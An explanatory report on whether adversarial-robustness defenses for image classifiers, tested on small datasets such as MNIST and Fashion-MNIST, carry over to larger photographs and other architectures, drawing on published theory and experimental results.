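# Does a defense tested on one neural network or a small dataset hold on others?

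## How defenses are tested, and what can change afterwards

A neural network that classifies images almost perfectly can fail when someone deliberately alters the images, even if the changes are too slight for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described this weakness in 2013, and researchers have been proposing defenses ever since. A defense is a training method, an added component or a procedure meant to keep a network behaving correctly under attack. Researchers usually test a defense on a few networks and datasets, often small ones, and then describe it as if it worked in general. Whether it works elsewhere depends on what changes between testing and use.

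*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a typical small result. Its network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a final layer that picks the class. The network sorts gray pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset into ten classes. After ordinary training, it classified 91.6% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, but none of them under attack. After adversarial training, a defense explained below, it classified 84.4% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and 68.2% when the attacker could shift every pixel by up to a fifth of the range from black to white.

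Suppose a retailer wants the same protection for a large network that sorts customers' photographs. Both the data and the network would be very different. A gray picture of 28 by 28 pixels holds 784 numbers, while a color photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for large networks, holds 150,528. There may be a thousand classes instead of ten, and more than a million training images instead of 60,000. Durgule's network has about 50,000 adjustable parameters, while the retailer's has millions. The retailer's network probably also has a different architecture, or layout of layers. It might be a ResNet, a deep convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers, or a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

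A defense can also fail when only the attacker changes. Durgule trained another copy of the small network against attacks half as large, up to a tenth of the pixel range. On the same pictures, its accuracy was 73.0% against attacks of that size and 8.4% when attacks could be twice as large. Durgule limits the conclusions to this one dataset and network, and it is the retailer who extends them to photographs.

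In the rest of this report, a setting is one combination of dataset, architecture and attack. A defense transfers if it works in settings other than the ones where its inventors developed and tested it.

### Attacks, scores and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define "slightly" with a limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. Given a natural input $x$ and a measure of distance $D$, an altered input $x'$ counts only if the network misclassifies it and $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$. Image researchers mostly measure distance with the L-infinity norm, under which the budget is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. Some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so Durgule's budget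 of 0.2 on the first scale equals 51 on the second.

Finding such an input is a search problem. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the network's loss $L$, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would do more harm. PGD moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has left the budget, and repeats:

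$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $\Pi$ the pulling-back step. Durgule ran 20 steps from each of three random starting points and counted a picture as lost if any run fooled the network.

Such a test produces two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Carlini and colleagues point out that anyone can estimate average performance by sampling a few hundred inputs, but computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack could lower it.

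Many papers report the attack success rate (ASR) instead. *E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. If an input that was wrong from the start counts as a failure, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the ASR. The paper's defense trains several "student" networks to imitate the softened outputs of a "teacher" network and averages their answers. With the same network design (apart from extra input channels for color) and a budget of 0.1 on every dataset, PGD's ASR was 1.9% on the handwritten digits in MNIST, 78.9% on Fashion-MNIST pictures and 88.7% on the small color photographs in CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies were therefore about 98%, 20% and 10%. Part of the drop probably comes from the budget, since 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 that researchers commonly allow on CIFAR-10.

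ASR is also used for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a network by tampering with its training data. The network behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of an image. For backdoors, ASR is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's intended output.

All these scores depend on how hard the tester tried to break the defense. Carlini and colleagues regard an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense it faces, as the most important part of any evaluation. Without one, a tester can be misled by gradient masking, their typical example, in which a defense distorts the gradients that PGD follows, so PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. E-SMAD's results contain a possible sign of this. Naseem and colleagues also ran the Basic Iterative Method, which Carlini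 and colleagues describe as nearly identical to PGD except for PGD's random first step. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 40.5% of the time, against 88.7% for PGD with the same budget and number of steps. Such a large gap between similar attacks probably means that the search is having trouble finding adversarial examples, and an attack built for this defense might well do better than either. The low figure on MNIST is suspect for the same reason.

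Adversarial training is the defense that comes up most often in what follows. Its standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \underset{(x,y)\text{ from }\mathcal{D}}{\text{average}}\;\; \max_{\delta\text{ in }\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

In the formula, the worst-case loss for a labeled image $(x, y)$ is the largest loss that any change $\delta$ allowed by the budget (the set $\mathcal{S}$) can cause. Training seeks the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average of this loss over images from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images with PGD as the network learns, and updates the parameters on the attacked images instead of the originals. Durgule used a common variant that gives clean and attacked images equal weight.

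The objective is attractive because a small worst-case loss on an image means that no permitted change to that image does much harm. But $\mathcal{D}$ is a particular kind of data, $\mathcal{S}$ a particular attacker, and $\theta$ the parameters of a particular architecture. Changing any of them creates a new optimization problem, whose lowest achievable loss may be much higher. For example, Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

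### The datasets

Five datasets account for most of the evidence. MNIST, from 1998, contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labeled selections from a collection of 80 million tiny images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet-1K is the classification part of a yearly contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The contest's organizers gathered photographs from Flickr and search engines and paid people online to check the labels.

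| Dataset | Contents | Image size | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, gray | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing, shoes, bags | 28 × 28, gray | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, color | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, people, objects, scenes | 32 × 32, color | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
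| ImageNet-1K | photographs of all kinds | varies; often 224 × 224 after cropping, color | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 100,000 (plus 50,000 for validation) |

The datasets also differ in the number of training images per class, which the totals don't show. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 per class, CIFAR-100 has only 500, and ImageNet-1K, despite its size, has between 732 and 1,300. ImageNet-1K's classes can also be similar to each other, as 120 of them are dog breeds. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and sometimes CIFAR-10 are called toy datasets, meaning small, easy datasets for quick experiments. Many defense papers test only on these.

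Fashion-MNIST exists because MNIST had become too easy. In *Fashion MNIST Year In Review* (2018), Han Xiao, who was then at the research arm of the online fashion retailer Zalando, recalls testing an image-generating model on MNIST. All the results looked equally good, however complex the model was, so he tried fashion pictures from the company's product database. He says he saved them in MNIST's file format to avoid writing new code for loading them.

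The published version of *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) kept that format so that it could serve as a "drop-in replacement", where a researcher only has to change the address from which the program fetches its data. The images began as front-view thumbnails of 70,000 products. A conversion program trimmed the edges, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels by skipping rows and columns, and sharpened the result. It then centered the image, reversed light and dark, and turned it gray. The dataset omits white products because they barely stood out from the pale studio background.

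Xiao complained on the web page accompanying *Fashion-MNIST*'s release that MNIST was too easy, overused by researchers, and unable to represent modern computer vision tasks. The page also repeats a joke that "if it does work on MNIST, it may still fail on others."

The new dataset partly addressed the first complaint. In its makers' own comparison, a support vector machine, a standard method from before deep learning, reached 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. The lower score leaves room to tell good methods from bad ones, though the network of Naseem and colleagues now reaches 94%. Because Fashion-MNIST copies MNIST's format, it didn't address the complaint about modern vision. Each image still shows one gray object, centered on a plain dark background, in one of ten classes. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025), which tests a defense on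 Fashion-MNIST, calls the dataset "fairly low-dimensional". Fashion-MNIST also loads as easily as MNIST, which encourages the same overuse.

Xiao and colleagues' paper concerns ordinary classification accuracy, not attacks. A dataset can be harder to classify than MNIST without resembling photographs in the ways that matter to an attacker.

### What "the defense transfers" can mean

Three different claims hide behind the phrase, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

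One claim is that the method works again, so that a new network trained with it, perhaps on new data, is also robust. Mądry and colleagues made a claim of this kind in 2017. On MNIST, their adversarially trained convolutional network had 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% against the strongest attack in their tests, with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used a wide ResNet and a budget of 8 out of 255, less than an eighth as large, and got 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% against the strongest attack. The method still provided some robustness on CIFAR-10, but much less, and they called the result "still far from satisfactory". Because the data, the network and the budget all changed together, the two results don't show which change caused the drop.

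In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) record how an attack shifts the activity inside one layer of a network, add random noise with the same pattern of correlations to that layer, and retrain the layers after it. On a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, at a budget of 0.16, the noise raised accuracy under a strong variant of PGD from zero to 33%. They then repeated the procedure on a vision transformer with CIFAR-10, measuring the noise pattern again, and saw signs of a similar benefit at budgets of 4 and 8 out of 255. The second test was much more limited. It left out the comparison with adversarial training, which had beaten the noise on the small network (74% against 57% at a budget of 0.1), and Preble and colleagues say they did not try a large range of architectures or datasets.

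*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a backdoor defense that separates tampered training images from clean ones. Without the defense, BadNets, a classic backdoor attack, succeeded 95.0% of the time on a VGG16 network and 90.5% of the time on a MobileNet V2. With it, the attack never succeeded on the first network and succeeded only 1.7% of the time on the second. This is good evidence for those two networks, but both are convolutional, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of backdoor defenses, warns that a defense may rely on features specific to one architecture.

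Papers that test several settings often vary one thing at a time. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) presents a method for auditing defended networks, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as its default. It also tests a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-1K and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but not a vision transformer on ImageNet-1K, which is close to what the retailer has. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), about attackers who tamper with a network's stored parameters, does test small transformers on ImageNet-1K, but cautions that results may differ for substantially larger models.

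A second claim is that a component built for one network protects another. Some defenses leave the classifier alone and work on its input. MagNet, one of those that Naseem and colleagues describe, has a detector that rejects suspicious images and a "reformer" that alters the rest to look more like normal images. Someone could move both from a small convolutional network to a ViT without retraining anything. That would take little work, but this claim is stronger than the first because nothing is adjusted to the new network or data. A reformer that has learned what digits look like can't correct a photograph of a dog. A detector may also depend on the classifier behind it. PNDetector, another defense of this kind, compares the classifier's outputs for an image and its negative, and a different classifier may respond to negatives differently. Even when developers refit such components, success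 on MNIST is a poor guide to success on other datasets, since several detectors that worked there failed on CIFAR-10.

The third claim is that a network that has already been defended, with its parameters fixed, will stay robust on new data. Durgule's network stayed robust on 68.2% of the Fashion-MNIST test pictures. Would it do as well on next year's catalog, shrunk to the same format, or on snapshots that customers took in bad light? Only $\mathcal{D}$ has changed, while the method and the network are the same. Some defenses come with a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can fool the network, but Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs generally cover a specific set of examples and don't guarantee robustness on any other input.

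The retailer can only be relying on the first of these claims. Durgule's trained network accepts one gray channel of 28 by 28 pixels and gives one of ten answers, so it cannot take in the customers' photographs as they are. Adversarial training also produces no separate component that could be moved to another network. The retailer would have to train the large network by the same method and attack it again, at a budget that makes sense for photographs, and the 68.2% is at most a reason to try this.

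Papers also use the word "transfer" for attacks, which is a different matter from whether a defense works on other networks. An adversarial example built to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture and training data, so an attacker without access to the target can practice on a substitute. Mądry and colleagues measured how well this works against their defended CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 50.0% under seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself, 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy without the defense. These figures describe one defended network under attacks from several sources. A paper can report excellent resistance to attacks transferred from many networks even if it tested its defense on only one.

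## Theory: why robustness can be easier on simple data

Mądry and colleagues' networks were much less robust on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but their tests couldn't show how much of the drop came from the data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a mathematical model to change only the data, while keeping the attacker fixed and allowing every possible network. They compared two artificial kinds of images that are equally easy to classify when nobody attacks, and found that a robust classifier needs many more training images for one kind than for the other.

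### The Gaussian model

In the Gaussian model, an image is a list of $d$ numbers and belongs to one of two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Class +1 has an average image $\theta$, and class −1 has its negative, $-\theta$. Every image is its class average plus independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise $g$, scaled to a standard deviation of $\sigma$ at each pixel:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g$$

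The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry is about 1 or −1. The learner sees labeled images but does not know $\theta$.

A single training image is enough to learn a usable classifier. The learner keeps $w = yx$ as a template, multiplies a new image by it pixel by pixel, adds up the products, and answers with the sign of the total. By Theorem 4 of the paper, this template very probably has an error rate of at most 1% if $\sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$ for some constant $c$. Each pixel adds about 1 to the total in the right direction, which makes a signal of about $d$. The noise terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is only of order $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$, which is at most $c^2 d$ under this condition on $\sigma$.

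Now let an attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. Theorem 5 covers a learner who averages the templates from $n$ training images. The error under attack is again very probably at most 1% if

$$n \ge \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } \epsilon \le \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \\ c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d} & \text{for } \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \le \epsilon \le \tfrac14 \end{cases}$$

For a fixed budget, the number of images therefore grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, $d$. Schmidt and colleagues' appendix shows that $c_2 = 64$ is sufficient when the noise is at most $d^{1/4}/32$. With a budget of 1/4, this gives 112 images for $d = 784$, the size of an MNIST digit, and 1,552 for $d = 150{,}528$, the size of a 224 by 224 color photograph.

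A cleverer learner cannot do much better. Theorem 6 takes noise of $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$ and a randomly drawn $\theta$, and considers any learning algorithm whatever, deep networks included. If the algorithm receives only

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

images (the constant here is a different one), its expected error under attack is at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$, which is practically a coin toss. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the number in Theorem 5.

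### A worked example

To lower the one-image template's total for an image of class +1, the attacker moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of the template's entry there. This reduces the total by $\epsilon|w_i|$ at pixel $i$ and by $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ overall, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ (the L1 norm) is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The total was about $d$ before the attack, so the attack cancels it when $\epsilon$ is about $d/\lVert w\rVert_1$, or 1 divided by the average absolute value of an entry.

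Suppose that every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1 and that $\sigma = d^{1/4}/2$. The entries of $w$ are then $\theta$'s entries plus noise of size $\sigma$, and the rest is arithmetic:

| | 28 × 28, gray | 224 × 224, color |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image ($d$) | 784 | 150,528 |
| Noise per pixel ($\sigma$) | 2.65 | 9.85 |
| Average clean total, in standard deviations above zero | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Average size of a template entry | 2.26 | 7.90 |
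| Budget that cancels the average total | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 | about 97% | about 1% |

Without an attacker, both classifiers are almost perfect, and the one for large images is slightly better. With the same budget of 0.2, one remains accurate and the other gets nearly everything wrong. (These budgets are in units of the class averages, so they are not comparable with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST.)

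The difference comes from noise in the template, left over from its training image. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) expands the total under attack and singles out the product of this leftover noise and the attacker's change, which is about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Random noise in a new image is unrelated to the noise in the template, so their products mostly cancel, whereas the attacker aligns the change at every pixel with the template so that the products add up. Averaging over $n$ images reduces the leftover noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. In the example, using 14 training images reduces the large template's noise from 9.85 to about 2.65, and the balance returns to 0.44. Fourteen is also the ratio of the square roots of the two image sizes, as one would expect from the theorem.

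The example depends on the choice to make the noise grow with the size of the image. Schmidt and colleagues scale it this way so that one training image is just enough for clean accuracy at every size. If the noise had stayed at 2.65, a classifier trained on a single large image would also have withstood an attack of 0.44. Enlarging a small picture by copying each pixel several times makes no difference, because the signal, the noise and the attacker's gain all grow by the same factor. Extra pixels hurt when each one carries weaker evidence about the class, so that the classifier has to add up many weak clues. Whether photographs are like this has to be tested, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have much less noise than their model.

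### Why no algorithm escapes

The proof of Theorem 6 looks at the problem from the learner's side. After $n$ images, the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is

$$m = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $n$ templates. As far as the learner can tell, the next image of class +1 will come from a Gaussian distribution centered on $m$, and the next image of class −1 from an identical one centered on $-m$. If no entry of $m$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract $m$ from every image of class +1 and add it to every image of class −1. Both classes then follow the same distribution, centered on zero, and any classifier is reduced to guessing.

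The entries of $m$ are small when $n$ is small compared with $\sigma^2$, because a small sample gets little weight. A typical entry has size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ such entries is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that size. Setting the largest entry equal to $\epsilon$ and solving for $n$ gives the bound, including its logarithm. The attacker needs only one change per class. That change works on new images and against every algorithm that learned from the same data, so attacks transfer even in this simple model.

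However, the bound is weak for images of realistic size. In the example with 150,528 numbers per image, the theorem proves that one training image is too few only when the attacker's budget is above roughly 0.5. With about four or more images, it gives no such proof for any budget below 1, and at a budget of 1 the attacker could erase the difference between the class averages anyway. The theorem describes how the number of images needed grows, but the retailer can't use it to work out how many photographs to collect.

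### Nearly binary images

Several defenses work well on MNIST, which seems to contradict all this. Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, offers an explanation. Each of its pixels is either −1 or +1, much as most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The class average $\theta$ becomes a pattern of −1s and +1s, and each pixel of an image matches its class's pattern with probability $\tfrac12 + \tau$. A small $\tau$ makes the classes hard to tell apart, as a large $\sigma$ did in the first model. If $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one training image is again enough for 99% clean accuracy (Theorem 8).

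For linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixels as the templates do, robustness is still expensive. By Theorem 9, for any budget below $3\tau$ and any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/2, a learner who produces linear classifiers has an expected error under attack of at least $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ if

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\epsilon^2\gamma^2 d}{\log(d/\gamma)}$$

With a budget close to $\tau$, this is again about $\sqrt{d}$ images, up to the logarithm. With a budget above $3\tau$, no linear classifier achieves a small error under attack, however many images it learned from. If $\tau = d^{-1/4}$, a pixel agrees with its pattern 69% of the time at MNIST's size and 55% at the photograph's. Even a learner who knew $\theta$ exactly and used it as a template would have an average total of $2\tau d$, from which an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can subtract $\epsilon d$. These amounts are equal when $\epsilon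 = 2\tau$, which is 0.38 for the small image and 0.10 for the large one.

Rounding every pixel before applying the template removes the problem, though the classifier is then no longer linear. Pixels at zero or above become +1, and the rest become −1. Every original pixel is exactly −1 or +1, so a change smaller than 1 cannot move it past zero, and rounding restores the original image perfectly. It follows (Theorem 10) that with rounding, the template from a single training image has at most 1% error under attack for every budget below 1, and the number of pixels no longer matters.

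A budget of 1 in this model corresponds to 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so Mądry and colleagues' MNIST budget of 0.3 is well within the range that rounding can undo. Rounding fails on photographs because they contain many intermediate shades. A pixel at 0.48 crosses the midpoint after a change of just over 0.02, which is within the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 (about 0.03). Rounding would also destroy much of the shading that the classifier needs.

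A defense can therefore succeed on MNIST because it rounds pixels, even if its designers didn't intend it to. Adversarial training, for example, can lead a network to learn a rounding step in its first layer. Schmidt and colleagues conjecture that many MNIST defenses succeed because of such rounding, and their experiments with a built-in rounding layer, described in the next section, support this. They conclude that defenses may have to be tailored to a dataset, and that a single broad method may not exist.

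### The same information at different distances

The Gaussian and Bernoulli models differ in many ways at once. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) isolate the essential point with a short proof that the lowest achievable clean error stays the same when every image is changed by an invertible rule $T$, meaning one that can always be undone. If $h$ is the best classifier for the original images, then undoing $T$ and applying $h$ gives the same answers on the changed images. No classifier can do better on the changed images, because applying $T$ and then that classifier would also beat $h$ on the originals.

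The argument does not hold for the error under attack, because the attacker perturbs the changed images, where a small step may correspond to a large step between the originals. For example, halving the contrast of every picture loses no information if the pixels are stored precisely enough, but it also halves all distances between pictures, so a perturbation budget of 0.1 now does the damage that 0.2 did before.

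Ding and colleagues' own example shows how large the effect can be. Let images be spread evenly over the cube $[0,1]^d$, so that every pixel is an independent random shade, and let the label depend on whether the first pixel is brighter than 1/2. A classifier that checks this pixel makes no clean errors. The attacker can defeat it only when the first pixel is within $\epsilon$ of 1/2, which is true of a share $2\epsilon$ of the images. Now apply an invertible rule that rearranges the cube so that the label depends on whether the average of all pixels is above 1/2. Clean error is still zero. But the average of many independent pixels is nearly always very close to 1/2, and the attacker can shift it by the whole of $\epsilon$ by moving every pixel together. The share of images open to attack is now at least

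$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\epsilon^2}$$

For images with 784 pixels, an attack with a budget of 0.1 raises the error from 20% to at least 96.8%. For images with 150,528 numbers each, it raises the error to more than 99.9%.

Both figures are for the classifier with the best clean accuracy, and the proof doesn't cover classifiers that give up some accuracy for robustness. After the rearrangement, a classifier that always gave the same answer would be useless, but its error under attack would be 50%, lower than 96.8%. Ding and colleagues also assume that training finds the best classifier. The next section covers their tests of real networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with altered pixel values.

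The proof shows that someone choosing a defense can't assume two datasets will give similar robustness just because they give similar clean accuracy. Clean accuracy depends only on which images go with which labels, while robustness also depends on how far apart the images are.

### Does a large image make robustness impossible?

Some theorists have concluded, more pessimistically, that every classifier of sufficiently large images must be vulnerable. They rely on the concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, almost all of the probability lies very close to any region that contains half of it. For images spread evenly over the cube, the share lying farther than $\epsilon$ from such a region is at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$, however many pixels there are. Distance here is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

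This limits how robust a classifier can be. Any one class usually occupies less than half of the cube, so the images outside it form a region of the required kind, and most of the class lies close to them. Ding and colleagues consider ten equally common classes and a classifier that never errs on clean images. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change the classifier's answer on at least 94% of those images. Spread evenly, that budget allows a change of 0.018 per pixel over 784 pixels, but only 0.0013 per number over 150,528 numbers, which is far too little to see.

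If this applied to photographs, the retailer could stop looking for a defense. But an image drawn evenly from the cube looks like the static on an untuned television, and photographs of shoes take up a minute part of the space of all possible pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how minute. The version of the theorem that they examine, by Shafahi and colleagues, doesn't require an even spread. It guarantees that the share of a class's images that are misclassified or open to attack is at least

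$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If a class is crowded into a small volume, $U$ is enormous, the expression falls below zero, and the guarantee is empty.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted the tightest box they could around each class in three collections (vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from AI image generators), aligning the box with the directions in which the images varied most. They expressed its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in an image. For the seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so each class was packed more tightly as the images grew. For the theorem to be informative at the attack sizes they observed, $\lambda$ would have to be around 0.0003 or less. Their estimates are rough because the method needs more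 images per class than were available, so they added altered copies, about a hundred for each seed photograph. However, an error of a few tenths in $\lambda$ would still leave it too large for the theorem to be informative.

Other researchers estimated concentration directly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affects robustness, reports that two such studies found that concentration allows far more robustness than existing defenses achieve. A later estimate that accounted for label uncertainty put the limit closer to what networks achieve on CIFAR-10. Concentration may explain part of the difficulty, but nobody has shown that it makes robustness on photographs impossible.

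Larger images may still be harder to defend for other reasons. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks, with and without defenses, on the same pictures at several resolutions. They measured the mean squared pixel change that fooled the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generated pictures. They interpret this as a curse of dimensionality, but that interpretation depends on how one measures the attack. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total L2 distance rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, depending on the collection, even though the change per pixel shrank. The change per pixel is what matters for a viewer and for budgets under the L-infinity norm. The researchers leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design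 of the networks.

### How far apart real classes are

Even if real classes occupy small regions, those regions may be too close together for a classifier to be robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet's classes). For every image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the L-infinity norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. If two classes are at least $2r$ apart, no image can be less than $r$ from both, so half of the smallest distance is the largest perturbation budget at which the classes don't overlap.

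| Dataset | Usual budget, according to Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half of that distance | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

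The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the budget is smaller than half the distance. Even the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST is below half the distance for that dataset, 0.369.

Yang and colleagues then prove that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Their classifier picks the class with the possible member closest to the image. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, the image stays within $r$ of its own class. Every other class was at least $2r$ away, so it is still more than $r$ away, and the classifier's answer does not change. Accuracy and robustness are therefore compatible on such data, contrary to earlier suggestions that improving one must reduce the other.

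This refutes the claim that a defense for photographs is impossible in principle, but the result has limits. Under the L-infinity norm, two pictures are at least 0.18 apart if a single pixel differs by that much, which is easy to achieve with thousands of pixels. Yang and colleagues also measured finite collections, and they note that rarer images of different classes may be closer together. Most importantly, their classifier requires knowing every possible member of every class. In practice, only the training images are available, and the one nearest to a new picture may well belong to the wrong class.

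This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues, because a robust classifier exists in their Gaussian model too. The true average $\theta$, used as a template, would almost never fail at a budget of 0.2, even for the large images in the worked example. The learner does not have enough data to find it. Real networks show a similar pattern. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide ResNet against PGD on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified almost all of the training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. On MNIST, the two figures were close together, at around 90%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

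MNIST has thousands of training images per class, wide gaps between classes, and nearly binary pixels that a network can round to black or white. ImageNet-1K has far fewer images per class, and its pixels are not close to binary. Good results on MNIST therefore don't show that a method works when data is scarce.

### When the extra data is unnecessary

According to Xiong and colleagues, Bhattacharjee and colleagues later proved that for linear classifiers, the gap between ordinary and robust learning grows in proportion to the number of dimensions when the budget is similar to the distance between the classes, and disappears when the budget is much smaller. The ratio of the budget to that distance therefore matters more than either alone. Two other groups showed that unlabeled images, which are cheaper, can make up for missing labeled ones in Schmidt and colleagues' model, and both found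 that extra unlabeled data helped on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Robustness is also harder to achieve because a defense must resist even the worst permitted change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes learning problems in which resisting all but a small share of the permitted changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while resisting every change takes many more. Good results against random noise are therefore poor evidence of robustness against an attacker, even on the same data.

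More data may not be enough either. Xiong and colleagues cite a proof by Li and colleagues that networks with a common type of unit can need a size exponential in the number of dimensions to generalize robustly, even if a straight boundary separates the classes. Xiong and colleagues also warn that most proofs in this field assume simple artificial distributions, chiefly uniform distributions and mixtures of Gaussian or Bernoulli distributions, and that real datasets do not meet these assumptions.

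The most direct theoretical result on transfer comes from Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. It concerns in-context learning, in which a trained network receives a few labeled examples together with the input to be classified and adapts to them without any change to its parameters. Kumano considers a simplified transformer, adversarially trained on $T$ different two-class tasks with $N$ clean examples each. On a new task from the same family, its error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order

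$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

With enough tasks and examples, the network becomes as robust on a new task as any classifier could be, without further adversarial training. It needs enough layers to match the complexity of the noise. Ordinary training does not produce this robustness even with unlimited data, unless the noise has an especially simple structure.

However, the tasks all use the same Gaussian mixture, only rotated or reflected, so distances, noise levels and class separation are the same in every task. These properties do change between Fashion-MNIST and a collection of photographs. A similar gap to the one Schmidt and colleagues found also appears here. To come equally close to the best possible error, the network needs one example for clean inputs but on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples for attacked ones.

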